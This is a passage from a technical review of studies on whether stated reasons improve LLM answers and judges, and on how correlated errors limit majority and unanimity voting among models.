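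On 8.9% of comparisons, all five judges agreed on a verdict that differed from the annotator's. If their errors had been independent, all five would have been wrong together less than 1% of the time. Requiring unanimity would not filter out any of these verdicts. In 57% of these cases, the judges preferred one answer where the annotator saw a tie. Some of the errors may be the annotator's, since only one person labelled each pair before a second reviewed it.

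Choosing judges from different developers would probably not have solved the problem. Judges from the same model family agreed about as much as other pairs did (0.30 against 0.29), apart from two closely related Llama models.

Only the vote with rationales is missing from the four measurements needed to estimate the interaction. Writing reasons could have made the judges' errors more alike if they all noticed the same superficial merits, or less alike if each noticed something different.

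### Rationales that support a wrong verdict

Mikhailov and colleagues tested whether a judge's wrong verdicts come with muddled reasons, which would help a person checking its work. They used 390 judge rationales in English, Norwegian and Urdu. Readers saw each rationale without the question or the answers and said which answer it favoured.

When the judge's verdict was wrong, the readers identified that verdict from 87% of the rationales and the annotator's choice from only 2%. When the verdict was right, they identified it from 85%. The rationales therefore supported wrong verdicts as clearly as right ones. Readers found reasoning that contradicted its own conclusion in only 1.8% of the rationales.

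The rationales did differ in content. The researchers compared them with the annotators' written reasons using a language-inference model, which estimates whether one text follows from another. On a scale of 0 to 100, rationales for right verdicts scored 36 to 39 for covering the human reasons, while those for wrong verdicts scored 21 to 23. This comparison is useful for studying judges, but it can't catch errors in ordinary use, because someone who has a person's reasons usually has that person's verdict too.

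### Judges that contradict themselves

Feng and colleagues evaluated judges without human labels by checking whether their verdicts were consistent. They used 650 questions with six answers each. A judge compared every pair of answers twice, the second time in reverse order, and a pair counted as inconsistent if the verdict changed. In the easy set, the six answers came from models of very different ability. In the hard set, all six came from Gemini 2.5 Flash, so they were much closer in quality.

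In the main experiment, 13 judges explained themselves before giving a verdict. The researchers then repeated it with an instruction to give the verdict alone. Averaging their results over the judges gives these figures:

| | Inconsistent pairs, with explanation | Inconsistent pairs, verdict alone | Judges that became less consistent without explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy set | 14.7% | 16.6% | 10 of 13 |
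| Hard set | 41.3% | 43.6% | 7 of 13 |

On the hard set, Qwen3-30B accounts for most of the change in the average. Its inconsistency rose from 41.3% with explanations to 64.9% without them. The average for the other 12 judges barely changed, from 41.3% to 41.9%, though some of them changed a lot. DeepSeek-V3's inconsistency, for instance, fell from 46.7% to 34.9% without explanations.

Feng and colleagues conclude that weaker models need to give reasons on hard pairs, whereas the best models don't. Several results don't fit that conclusion. GPT-4o-mini, one of the least consistent judges on the hard set, improved from 50.2% to 41.7% when it stopped giving reasons. Qwen3-4B, which is much smaller than Qwen3-30B, was almost unaffected.

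A judge can also be consistent without being accurate, for example by calling every pair a tie. Feng and colleagues found that less consistent judges made more errors on questions with known answers, with a rank correlation of 0.89, so consistency is a reasonable guide when comparing models. But this doesn't establish that a prompt that makes one model more consistent also makes it more accurate.

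Writing grading criteria had a clearer benefit. When a judge wrote them once for each question and used them for every pair, inconsistency fell by 16.1%. Feng and colleagues think judges otherwise change their standards from one pair to the next. An ordinary explanation can't prevent this, because the judge writes a new one for each pair.

### Quoting evidence for a label

In some labelling tasks, the reason can be a quotation from the document, which is easier to check. Elbakian and Carton (2025), in *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning*, had GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro label 300 items from each of five datasets. The models gave the label alone, quoted their evidence before the label, or quoted it afterwards. All three prompts included solved examples. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with giving the label alone.

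| Task | GPT-4, evidence first | GPT-4, label first | Gemini, evidence first | Gemini, label first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this answer right, given a passage? (MultiRC) | −3.2 | +0.4 | −1.8 | −0.7 |
| Does an abstract support a scientific claim? (SciFact) | −1.0 | +2.7 | +2.1 | +1.7 |
| Is a comment a personal attack? (WikiAttack) | −3.4 | +1.3 | −1.3 | +2.5 |
| Which treatment did better in a trial? (Evidence Inference) | +7.9 | +6.1 | +6.4 | +7.2 |
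| Does medical evidence support a health claim? (HealthFC) | +5.0 | +10.2 | +3.2 | +2.2 |

Requiring models to support their labels helped on the last two tasks. It made little difference on the other three and sometimes hurt. Elbakian and Carton suggest that the requirement is more useful for longer documents, which is plausible because the relevant passage is easier to miss in a full trial report than in a short comment.

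However, the models gained on the same two tasks when they quoted the evidence after the label, too late to affect it. GPT-4's gain on HealthFC was twice as large in that order. Some other part of the prompt must therefore explain much of the improvement. The solved examples may have taught the models what to look for, because in the evidence prompts they also included the passages that human annotators had marked.

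The published counts also imply that Elbakian and Carton left replies with no valid quotation out of the evidence-first scores. On Evidence Inference, this removed 40% of GPT-4's replies, so its accuracy of 88.8% means 159 right answers out of 179. GPT-4 would have needed to get about 69% of the 121 missing items right to match the 80.9% it scored when giving only the label. If the missing items were also the hardest to label, the real gain could be much smaller than 7.9 points, or there might be none. Gemini's HealthFC result is more reliable because it leaves out only one reply, but its gain of 3.2 points is only about ten items.

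The models did much better when given the right evidence. With the human-marked passages in the prompt, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 73.3% to 94.7% on HealthFC and from 84.3% to 94.7% on SciFact. In *Can LLM-Generated Textual Explanations Enhance Model Classification Performance?*, Dhaini, Vladika and colleagues (2025) trained four small classifiers to decide whether one sentence follows from another, with or without a written explanation. Explanations by GPT-4o mini raised average accuracy by 17 to 19 points, and explanations by people raised it by 29. All these gains came from reasons supplied to the models. A model that writes its own may quote the wrong passage or defend the wrong label.

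### What separates the cases

Stating reasons may help when there is a real difference that the model could find but might overlook, which would explain many of these results. In Feng and colleagues' easy set, one answer was often plainly better, and explaining usually made the judges more consistent. In the hard set, the answers were so similar that a judge could find something to praise in either, and explaining had mixed effects. The evidence tasks fit this explanation loosely, since the gains came where the relevant passage was probably hardest to find.

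The same idea might explain why rationales lowered the scores in Mikhailov and colleagues' separate calls. Having to explain which answer is more truthful may lead a judge to report a difference even when the answers are equally truthful. The losses were largest for truthfulness (4.6 points) and safety (1.7 points), the two criteria for which annotators called the most ties (72% and 95% of comparisons). For overall quality, where only 14% were ties, rationales made almost no difference. Among the seven most dependable judges, accuracy fell by 4.0 points, twice as much as macro-F1. That could happen if the judges called fewer ties, because accuracy gives more weight to the most common label than macro-F1 does.

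The results only partly fit this explanation. Safety had more ties than truthfulness but a smaller loss, and the same seven judges showed no loss when they graded the same pairs in joint calls. Counting how often each judge answered "tie" with and without a rationale would test the explanation directly.

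## Does removing the stated reasons also remove the reasoning?

Removing the stated reasons often doesn't remove the reasoning. In 2026, researchers turned thinking off or down to its minimum in six models, but the models still worked through nearly every open-ended maths question in their visible replies. When the researchers strictly instructed them to give no reasoning, some of the models stopped, and their accuracy fell by between 6 and 49 points. Comparing answers with and without stated reasons can therefore understate how much reasoning contributes to accuracy.

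### Four changes in one instruction

An instruction to state reasons first changes at least four things about a reply. The model writes more tokens before the answer, and those tokens have content that it can use. The format of the reply changes, and with it the chance that a program will find the answer. Finally, the answer now comes after the reasons. Each change needs its own comparison:

| What changes | Comparison that isolates it |
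|---|---|
| Number of tokens | A direct answer against an answer after meaningless filler |
| Content | A rationale against filler, or a wrong rationale, of the same length |
| Format | The same requested content in prose and in a structured form |
| Order | Rationale-first against answer-first, with the same request otherwise |

Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?*, tested whether the content of a rationale affects the decisions of models that control cars and robots. When they replaced the model's rationale with a wrong one but kept the image and the model fixed, the F1 score for navigation fell from 72.1% to 11.8%. They also describe controls that use random text or padding to separate the effect of the content from that of the extra tokens.

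The drop shows that the model's decision depended heavily on the text before it. It doesn't show that the model's own rationales helped, since a model can also depend on text that makes its decisions worse. Lin and colleagues got better results from models that chose the action first and explained it afterwards, but they had also trained those models differently, so the order may not account for the whole improvement.

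### What models write with thinking switched off

*Thinking Inertia* covers three sizes of Qwen3, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3-Flash. The models answered yes-or-no, multiple-choice and open-ended questions in up to six modes:

1. Thinking on.
2. Thinking off, with no further instruction.
3. Thinking off, plus "Think step by step."
4. Thinking off, with a very short lead-in allowed but no explanation.
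5. Thinking off, plus "Give the final answer directly without any reasoning."
6. Thinking off, with the reply already begun for the model as "The answer is", so that it had to continue from there.

For Gemini, "off" meant the lowest available setting, which may still allow some private reasoning.

The researchers needed more than one measure of the text before the answer, because a reply such as "The correct answer is: B" contains extra words but no reasoning. The *empty-thinking rate* is the share of replies that consist of the answer alone. The *explicit inference rate* is the share in which the text before the answer includes at least one step of reasoning, such as a calculation or the elimination of an option. GPT-5.5 judged whether the text contained such a step, without seeing the final answer or knowing which model wrote the reply. On a sample of 600 replies, its judgements matched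 those of five human annotators 98.8% of the time on average. A third measure scored how relevant the text was to the question.

| Replies with explicit inference | Thinking off | Thinking off, told not to reason |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 5.2% | 0.1% |
| Multiple choice | 45.6% | 5.4% |
| Open-ended | 99.7% | 62.0% |

DeepSeek-V4-Flash showed explicit inference in 99.9% of its open-ended replies with thinking off. The researchers call this persistence "thinking inertia".

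The form of a question affects how much a model writes, even when the problem is the same. The researchers took multiple-choice questions with numerical answers and rewrote them as open questions or as yes-or-no questions about a proposed answer. With thinking off, Qwen3-32B reasoned visibly on 87% of the multiple-choice versions, 90% of the open versions and 37% of the yes-or-no versions. The subject also matters. On four-option MMLU questions, the same model reasoned visibly on 4% of those in the humanities and 60% of those in science, technology, engineering and mathematics.

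### What happened when models complied

Five of the six models let users turn thinking off completely. For these five, the strict instruction in mode 5 raised the share of bare answers to open-ended questions from almost zero to about 40%, and average accuracy fell by about 15 points. Those averages combine models that followed the instruction with models that ignored it:

| Model | Bare answers, GSM8K | Change in accuracy, GSM8K | Bare answers, MATH | Change in accuracy, MATH |
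|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0% | +0.1 | 2.0% | +0.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 93.2% | −49.0 | 26.8% | −6.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.5% | +0.9 | 1.2% | −1.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 86.8% | −25.1 | 60.9% | −16.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | −22.7 | 99.8% | −28.5 |

(Changes are in percentage points, from mode 2 to mode 5.)

Accuracy fell when a model stopped reasoning but hardly changed otherwise. On yes-or-no questions, however, all five models stayed within 1.5 points of their earlier accuracy even though they gave almost only bare answers. Multiple-choice accuracy was fairly stable on MMLU, where the largest loss was 4.6 points, but all five models lost between 1.6 and 11.3 points on the harder MMLU-Pro.

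A few words before the answer did little by themselves to improve accuracy. In mode 4, Qwen3-32B never gave a bare answer on GSM8K, but it got only 51.8% right, compared with 44.4% under the strict instruction and 93.4% with thinking simply turned off. This suggests that the working matters more than extra words, though a short lead-in is a weak test of how longer filler might affect accuracy.

Mode 6 gave the model the least room to reason. The researchers ran it on DeepSeek and the three Qwen models and scored only the first answer, even if the model corrected itself later. Average accuracy on open-ended questions fell from 84% with thinking off to 33% in Mode 6. Formatting explains some of DeepSeek's losses, since about a third of its first answers across all question types were empty or unreadable. The Qwen models had almost no such failures, yet their average on open-ended questions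 still fell from about 83% to 31%. Some reasoning got through even in this mode, as when Qwen3-235B filled the space for the answer with "170 + 23 − 20 − 13 = 160".

### How leftover reasoning hides the effect

Suppose a model is right with probability R when it reasons and D when it doesn't, and that it reasons anyway in a share *s* of its supposedly direct replies. The accuracy of those replies is then *s*R + (1 − *s*)D, and the measured rationale effect is

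R − [*s*R + (1 − *s*)D] = (1 − *s*)(R − D).

The measured effect is the true effect, R − D, multiplied by 1 − *s*. If 99.7% of the direct replies contain reasoning, a true effect of 50 points would appear as 0.15 points. The formula assumes that unrequested reasoning is as useful as requested reasoning and that models skip it equally often on easy and hard questions. The second assumption is doubtful, because models may skip reasoning more often on easy questions.

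Qwen3-32B shows the same pattern on GSM8K. It scored 94.2% when told to think step by step and 93.4% with thinking turned off but no strict instruction, so comparing these two modes gives an effect of only 0.8 points. Comparing the step-by-step prompt with the strict instruction gives an effect of 49.8 points.

This bias is largest on the calculation tasks where reasons help most. It is much smaller on yes-or-no questions, because many models do give bare answers to them. With thinking off, Qwen3-32B gave only bare answers on both StrategyQA and BoolQ, a set of questions about short passages. Turning thinking on raised its StrategyQA accuracy from 71.3% to 81.5% but left BoolQ unchanged at about 89%. The lack of a gain on BoolQ is therefore probably real, but a similar result on a maths test would need to be checked against the replies.

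A model can also fail to reason when told to, which again makes the measured effect too small. GPT-5.4 still gave mostly bare answers to yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions when told to think step by step.

Changes in default behaviour may also explain why telling models to reason seemed to help less over time. *Large Language Models' Reasoning Stalls* (2025) compares models from December 2023 and August 2024 on true-or-false reasoning questions. The older models usually replied with one word by default and benefited from instructions to reason. The newer ones wrote much longer replies by default and gained very little from the instructions, though the reasoning itself may have been just as valuable as before.

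### Reasons that come too late to matter

Tests that vary the order of answer and reasons avoid some of these problems, because reasons that a model writes after its answer cannot have caused it. A full test has three conditions: a direct answer, an answer followed by reasons, and reasons followed by an answer. Comparing the first two measures the effect of being asked to explain, and comparing the last two measures the effect of giving the reasons first. In Elbakian and Carton's evidence tasks, quoting evidence after the label brought much of the same gain as quoting it before.

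The test fails if the model reasons privately first, because the answer then follows a rationale whatever the visible order. The test also depends on the model writing from left to right. *Thinking Out of Order* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) showed this with diffusion language models, which start with a blank text of fixed length and fill it in over many steps, settling the words predicted with the most confidence first. On simple additions, one such model, LLaDA, settled its answer after about 10 of 256 steps. On the hardest formulas it took about 203 steps, so much of the reasoning could settle before the answer even though it appeared after it in the text.

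LLaDA's accuracy on GSM8K was almost the same whether it gave its reasoning or its answer first. Qwen2.5-7B, which writes from left to right, scored only about 23% when it had to answer first. Yu and colleagues report this as a 67% loss, but it isn't clear whether they mean 67% of its original accuracy or 67 percentage points. Either way, it lost more than 45 points.

Outside mathematics, the effects of order are less predictable. Liang, Rippe and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision-Language Reasoning via Generation Order Interventions*, tested Qwen-VL and LLaVA, two 7-billion-parameter models that take images as well as text. They kept the instructions and output format the same and changed only whether the reasons came before or after the answer. Putting reasons first raised Qwen-VL's F1 score for recognising that an image contradicted a sentence from 52.1% to 79.2%,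 but lowered LLaVA's from 75.6% to 62.4%. On 1,075 easier questions that require outside knowledge, order made less than 2 points of difference to either model. The gaps were larger on the 70 harder questions, but amounted to only three questions for Qwen-VL and seven for LLaVA.

Another of their tests shows how order can change answers without changing ability. Qwen-VL had to decide which of two images matched a caption:

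| Qwen-VL's accuracy | Reasons first | Answer first |
|---|---|---|
| First image is correct | 71.5% | 42.5% |
| Second image is correct | 55.5% | 82.5% |
| Average | 63.5% | 62.5% |

The order of the reasons and the answer mostly changed which position the model favoured. Replies that gave reasons first also had more formatting errors, so some of the differences between orders may reflect how easily a program could read the answer.

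Liang and colleagues treat a large difference between explaining first and answering first as a sign that the explanations don't reflect how the model decides. That inference is questionable, because a model that uses its reasons to reach an answer should change some of its answers when the reasons come afterward. Matching answers in both orders could equally mean that the reasons had no influence.

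An order test can also measure how much stating reasons shifts choices that have no right answer. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) asked models to respond to an affordable-housing survey as homeowners or renters with a given party identity. Each model answered the same prompts with a choice alone, a choice followed by reasons, and reasons followed by a choice. The table compares the last two formats with the choice alone, over 360 answers per model.

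| Model | Choices changed, choice first | Choices changed, reasons first | Average shift in support, reasons first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.4% | 35.3% | −0.356 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 3.6% | 20.6% | −0.161 |
| Phi-4 14B | 20.6% | 29.7% | −0.011 |

(Support is on a four-point scale.)

Gemma's average choice shifted far more than Phi-4's because most of Gemma's changes were towards less support. Phi-4 changed almost as many choices, but 15.3% of its choices became less supportive and 14.4% became more supportive, so the changes nearly cancelled out.

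In the choice-first column, Gemma almost never changed its choice when the explanation came afterwards, so writing the reasons first probably did change its choices. Phi-4 changed a fifth of its choices even when the reasons came too late to affect them. The researchers drew each reply at random, so some of those changes may be ordinary variation between runs. Running the choice-only prompt twice would measure that variation.

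The stated reasons also depended on the order. All three models mentioned distance 14 to 34 percentage points more often when they gave reasons first. The reasons a model gives in one format are therefore poor evidence of why it made a choice in another.

### Reasoning fields and answer fields

Developers often ask models to reply in JSON, a text format made of named fields, so that software can read the replies. The order of the fields then determines whether the model writes its reasons before or after its answer.

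In Dylan Castillo's *Structured outputs* (2024), GPT-4o answered a set of reasoning questions three times with the reasoning field before the answer field and three times with the order reversed. It got 46.7% right with the reasoning first and 33.3% with the answer first, a statistically significant difference. *Does Field Ordering Affect Model Performance?*, a blog post, found a much smaller effect. Four GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models identified the styles of paintings, and the order changed their accuracy by less than 2 points. In a harder version of the task, the models then had to use the style's number to pick a string of the right length from a list. Putting the reasoning first raised GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy from 3.9% to 10.2%, but the other three again changed by less than 2 points. Since no model scored much above 10% on this version, most of the errors had a cause other than field order.

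Output fields may not appear in the order a developer requests. In *The good, the bad, and the ugly of Gemini's structured outputs*, Castillo traces a drop in Gemini's performance to an interface that sorted the fields alphabetically, which put "answer" before "reasoning". *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding* (2026) reports that changing only the field names can also raise or lower accuracy, depending on the model and task.

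JSON can also reduce accuracy when the model still states its reasons. Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, gave models 100 hard maths problems and asked for a step-by-step solution and the same other content in either prose or JSON. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 80.7% in prose and 52.5% in JSON, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 89% in both. Haiku often ran out of tokens, which explains much of its loss. GPT-4o-mini also did much worse in JSON, and quadrupling its token limit didn't remove the gap. When Fan let Haiku reason freely and convert the result to JSON afterwards, its accuracy rose from 54.3% to 82.0%.

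An experiment that compares a free-form chain of thought with a direct answer in JSON therefore mixes two effects. The most extreme case in Fan's tests was a forced function call, in which the model must reply with a structured message to another program. GPT-4o-mini wrote no reasoning before the call, and its accuracy fell from 60% to 10%. The missing reasons and the format may both have contributed to that loss, but we can't tell from this comparison how much each did.

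### Asking for reasons after private reasoning

A reasoning model may already have settled on an answer before it begins its visible reply. Asking for reasons can still give the model a second chance to detect a mistake, and it gives a person or another model something to check. It can also change how the model presents its answer, and therefore whether a program reads it correctly.

The most direct measurement is still from Meincke and colleagues, who found in 2025 that adding an instruction to think step by step made only a small difference, in either direction, to three reasoning models. No known study repeats that test on the models of late 2026. *Does Field Ordering Affect Model Performance?* suggests that field order should matter little to reasoning models for the same reason, but the post has no results for such models.

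*Thinking Inertia* provides some indirect evidence from Gemini-3-Flash, whose accuracy rose by 11.0 points on GSM8K, 12.6 on MATH and 22.0 on MMLU-Pro under the strict instruction to leave out reasoning. The model may still have reasoned privately at its lowest setting, so a shorter visible reply doesn't necessarily mean it reasoned less. Formatting probably explains part of the gain. Across the first five modes, about 13% of Gemini's replies had no final answer in the required box, compared with less than 1% for GPT-5.4, DeepSeek and the largest Qwen model. If the strict instruction mainly helped Gemini put its answer in the box, then stating reasons had lowered its score without making its decisions worse. Counting the replies without a boxed answer in each mode would show how much of the gain came from formatting.

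## What does probability predict when several models must agree?

If models make mistakes independently, requiring them to agree unanimously magnifies any change in their individual accuracy. Suppose giving reasons raises the accuracy of each of three models from 75% to 80%. Removing the reasons would more than double the share of agreed answers that are wrong, although accuracy on those answers would fall by only 2 percentage points. Real models share many mistakes, which weakens this effect. Reasons could also affect the results by making the models' mistakes more or less alike.

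### Three independent models

Take a yes-or-no question and k models, each right with probability p. The models are independent, so one model's mistake makes another's no more likely. They are all right with probability pᵏ and all wrong with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. With only two options, models that are all wrong also agree with one another, so:

- coverage = pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ
- agreed-answer accuracy = pᵏ / [pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ]
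- odds that an agreed answer is right = (p / (1 − p))ᵏ

A model with 80% accuracy has odds of 4 to 1 of being right. When three such models agree, the odds are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 1, or a 98.5% chance of being right. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) gives an equivalent formula for people who consult several AI systems. When k such models agree, the group's log-odds are k times one model's, so a change in each model's log-odds changes the group's by k times as much.

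If removing the reasons lowers each model's accuracy to 75%, its odds of being right fall to 3 to 1, and the odds that an agreed answer is right fall to 27 to 1. A majority vote of three models is right when all three or exactly two are right, which has probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p).

| Three independent models | With reasons | Without reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of each model | 80.0% | 75.0% |
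| Majority-vote accuracy | 89.6% | 84.4% |
| Agreed-answer accuracy | 98.5% | 96.4% |
| Coverage under a unanimity rule | 52.0% | 43.8% |

### Does the effect grow in a group?

Removing the reasons lowers accuracy by 5.0 percentage points for a single model, 5.2 for the majority vote, and only 2.0 for the agreed answers. But the error rate grows by a larger factor among agreed answers than for a single model. It rises from 1.5% to 3.6% among agreed answers, which is 2.3 times as high, and from 20% to 25% for a single model, which is 1.25 times as high.

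Over 1,000 questions, the models would all agree on 512 right answers and 8 wrong ones if they stated reasons, and on about 422 right and 16 wrong if they didn't. Omitting reasons therefore does harm mainly by leaving more questions without a unanimous answer, which matters less if people can answer those questions with little effort.

The effect on a majority vote also depends on how accurate the models were to begin with. If each model's accuracy falls from 65% to 60%, the accuracy of a vote of three independent models falls by 7.0 points, but if each model falls from 90% to 85%, the vote falls by only 3.3. The interaction would be +2.0 points in the first case and −1.7 in the second, even though reasons raised each model's accuracy by 5 points in both. For small changes, a vote of three magnifies the effect only when each model's accuracy is between about 21% and 79%. An experiment that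 finds an interaction would need to rule out this arithmetic as the explanation before concluding that reasons have a separate effect on groups.

The difference between the majority and unanimity rules grows with the size of the group. According to the *Condorcet jury theorem*, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785, if independent voters are each right more than half the time on a question with two options, the majority's accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows. Under a unanimity rule, coverage shrinks towards zero. Sasahara and colleagues calculate that with 20 independent advisers, each 90% accurate, the majority is right more than 99.999% of the time. Yet all 20 will agree on only about 12% of questions, and at least two advisers will be on each side about 61% of the time. Disagreement in a large group therefore doesn't by itself mean that the majority is unreliable.

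### When models share mistakes

Models that learned from similar text may misunderstand the same question in the same way. A simple way to represent this is to suppose that, with probability c, all three models give the same answer, which is right with probability p. Otherwise, they answer independently, and each is right with probability p. The chance that all three are right is then cp + (1 − c)p³, and the chance that all three are wrong is c(1 − p) + (1 − c)(1 − p)³.

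| c | Agreed-answer accuracy, p = 80% | Agreed-answer accuracy, p = 75% | Coverage, p = 80% | Coverage, p = 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.5% | 96.4% | 52.0% | 43.8% |
| 0.3 | 90.1% | 85.8% | 66.4% | 60.6% |
| 0.5 | 86.3% | 81.5% | 76.0% | 71.9% |

When models share mistakes, they agree more often, but their agreement is less reliable. Shared mistakes also reduce how much requiring unanimity magnifies the effect of stating reasons. At c = 0.3, removing the reasons multiplies the error rate among agreed answers by 1.4, compared with 2.3 for independent models. As c approaches 1, the group behaves like a single model.

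Reasons could also change c. With p fixed at 80%, lowering c from 0.5 to 0.3 raises agreed-answer accuracy from 86.3% to 90.1%. That gain is almost as large as the one from making every model 5 points more accurate at c = 0.3, so reasons could make a group's agreed answers more accurate even if they made no single model more accurate. But the models would agree less often. Over 1,000 questions, the group would give 38 fewer wrong answers and 58 fewer right ones.

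Reasons could also make each model more accurate without making their agreed answers more accurate. If reasons raised each model's accuracy from 75% to 80% but also raised c from 0.3 to 0.53, the accuracy of agreed answers would stay at 85.8%.

On questions with more than two options, models can be wrong without agreeing. Suppose three independent models are each 80% accurate and spread their mistakes evenly over three wrong options. When all three agree, they would be right 99.8% of the time, compared with 98.5% if there were only one wrong option. The benefit disappears if all their mistakes fall on the same wrong option.

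### How alike real models' mistakes are

In this simple model, c equals the error correlation between any two models, so published correlations suggest realistic values for c. Liu measured an average correlation of 0.68 between repeated samples of one model, 0.52 between models from the same family and 0.47 between models from different developers. When three models that are each 80% accurate agree on a yes-or-no question, those values imply that their answer is right 83.6%, 86.0% and 86.8% of the time, respectively. Different models are the better choice, but their errors are still far from independent.

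Majority votes also fall short of the accuracy that independence predicts. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) combined three classifiers that identify speakers at city council meetings, all built on the same model. Their accuracies were 84.7%, 86.7% and 85.2%. If their errors had been independent, a majority vote would have reached 94.3%, but the actual vote reached 87.7%, one point above the best classifier.

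A majority vote can also be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 15 models reached 84.3% by majority vote, while the best one scored 90.5% alone. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

Researchers often convert the error correlation, ρ, into an *effective number* of independent voters, k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ), where k is the number of models. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, equivalent to about 2.2 independent voters. Adding more models with the same correlation could not raise that figure above 2.6. All nine models agreed on 319 of 1,000 items, and 90.9%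 of those answers matched the majority of 100 human annotators. Independent models would have been right on virtually all of them. The annotators often disagreed about these items, so some of the answers that differed from the majority may be defensible.

An average correlation is not enough to predict a vote's outcome. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two responses was better. The table compares the results with the simple model's predictions when c equals the measured correlation.

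| Set of comparisons | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Predicted vote | Actual vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench (400 pairs) | 92% | 0.56 | 94.7% | 93.3% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF (300 pairs) | 71% | 0.60 | 74.5% | 68.0% |

The prediction is close on RewardBench, but on PKU-SafeRLHF the vote was less accurate than the average judge. That can happen if two judges often share a mistake that the third avoids, because the two outvote the third. The simple model leaves out this possibility because it assumes that judges share mistakes either all together or not at all.

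What the models have in common also matters. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that a very large vote on a two-option question fails only when the shared influence makes each voter more likely to be wrong than right. A large enough vote still gets the right answer when a hard question lowers each voter's accuracy from 90% to 60%, but adding voters doesn't correct a misconception that most of them share.

A unanimous answer from a large group can be less reliable than one from a small group. In the simple model with p = 80% and c = 0.3, agreed-answer accuracy is 90.1% for three models but only 84.0% for ten. Ten independent models would rarely all agree, so when ten do, the most likely explanation is that they share a result. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) reports a similar effect in a more realistic model. When voters' errors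 are more alike on bad proposals than on good ones, approval by all nine voters can be weaker evidence of quality than approval by eight.

### The price of unanimity in practice

Two studies of medical and scientific abstracts measured the benefits and drawbacks of a stricter rule. In *Beyond human gold standards*, Courvoisier, Buitrago-Garcia and colleagues (2025) asked eight small models whether each of 1,020 rheumatology trials tested a drug, and tried every combination of the models. The table shows the median results.

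| Agreement required | Accuracy of accepted answers | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 3 models | 92.9% | 99.8% |
| 3 of 4 models | 96.2% | 91.8% |
| 4 of 5 models | 97.8% | 86.6% |
| 3 of 3 models | 98.2% | 76.1% |

For three models, these medians imply about 72 wrong answers under the two-of-three rule and 14 under unanimity. Unanimity leaves about 242 more abstracts for people to read, or roughly four for each error it avoids. Requiring four of five models to agree gives nearly the same accuracy and leaves far fewer abstracts to read, but it means running two more models.

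Most individual models scored close to 90%. Three independent models at that level would reach 97.2% by majority vote, well above the observed 92.9%, so shared mistakes probably limited the vote's accuracy here too.

The answer key may have favoured answers the models agreed on. When at least four models contradicted the original human label, a reviewer who could see the models' justifications checked the label again, and 38 labels changed in the models' favour. The reviewer didn't recheck labels on which people and models agreed, so any mistakes they shared stayed in the key. The prompt always asked for an explanation before the answer, so the study can't show what the figures would be without reasons.

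*Using full agreement across multiple large language models for title-and-abstract screening* (Hilkenmeier, Stoltenberg and Stierle, 2026) compared the two rules on six sets of abstracts. Three models decided whether each abstract was relevant to a planned review.

| Set of abstracts | Majority-vote accuracy | Agreed-answer accuracy | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bannach-Brown | 92% | 96% | 79% |
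| Meijboom | 72% | 81% | 57% |
| Menon | 84% | 96% | 61% |
| Measles | 90% | 94% | 82% |
| New set, 471 abstracts | 95% | 99% | 85% |
| New set, 2,499 abstracts | 92% | 98% | 82% |

The higher accuracy that Hilkenmeier and colleagues describe as better performance is statistically significant, but the whole gain comes from leaving out cases where the models disagreed, as with Liu's panel. Judging from the rounded figures, the majority vote was right on roughly 60% to 77% of the abstracts left out. Unanimity is therefore most useful for deciding which abstracts a person should read, as the researchers recommend. It can also be unreliable, since nearly one in five unanimous labels in the Meijboom set was wrong.

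Liu defines the *shared-error floor* as the share of questions on which every model gives the same wrong answer. No rule based on agreement can catch these errors. Liu calculates the floor by multiplying the chance that all the models are wrong by the chance that they then all choose the same wrong answer. The floor was low for competition mathematics, where wrong answers tend to differ, and much higher for MMLU-Pro, where the models chose from up to ten options.

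| Four models from different developers | Shared-error floor | Agreed-answer accuracy | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 0.4% | 99.5% | 85% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 3.0% | 76.9% | about 13% |
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 14.3% | 70.2% | about 48% |

(The last two coverage figures follow from the other columns.)

The GPQA figures rest on only 26 unanimous answers, six of which were marked wrong. Liu examined those six and found that two were right but in a form the grading program didn't recognise. Counting those two as right would raise accuracy on unanimous answers to about 85%. In the other four, all the models had followed the same convention or assumption. On one chemistry question, for example, they all gave the energy per mole when the answer key gave it per gram.

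### Does reasoning make mistakes more alike?

If there are many ways to reason badly, writing out reasons may lead models to different wrong answers, which is close to the idea behind self-consistency. But if the models learned the same faulty arguments, it may lead more of them to the same one.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tended to have more similar errors, and Hossain and colleagues found the same for recent leading models on RewardBench. If stating reasons makes models more accurate, it might also make their errors more similar. However, these studies compare different models, not the same models with and without reasons.

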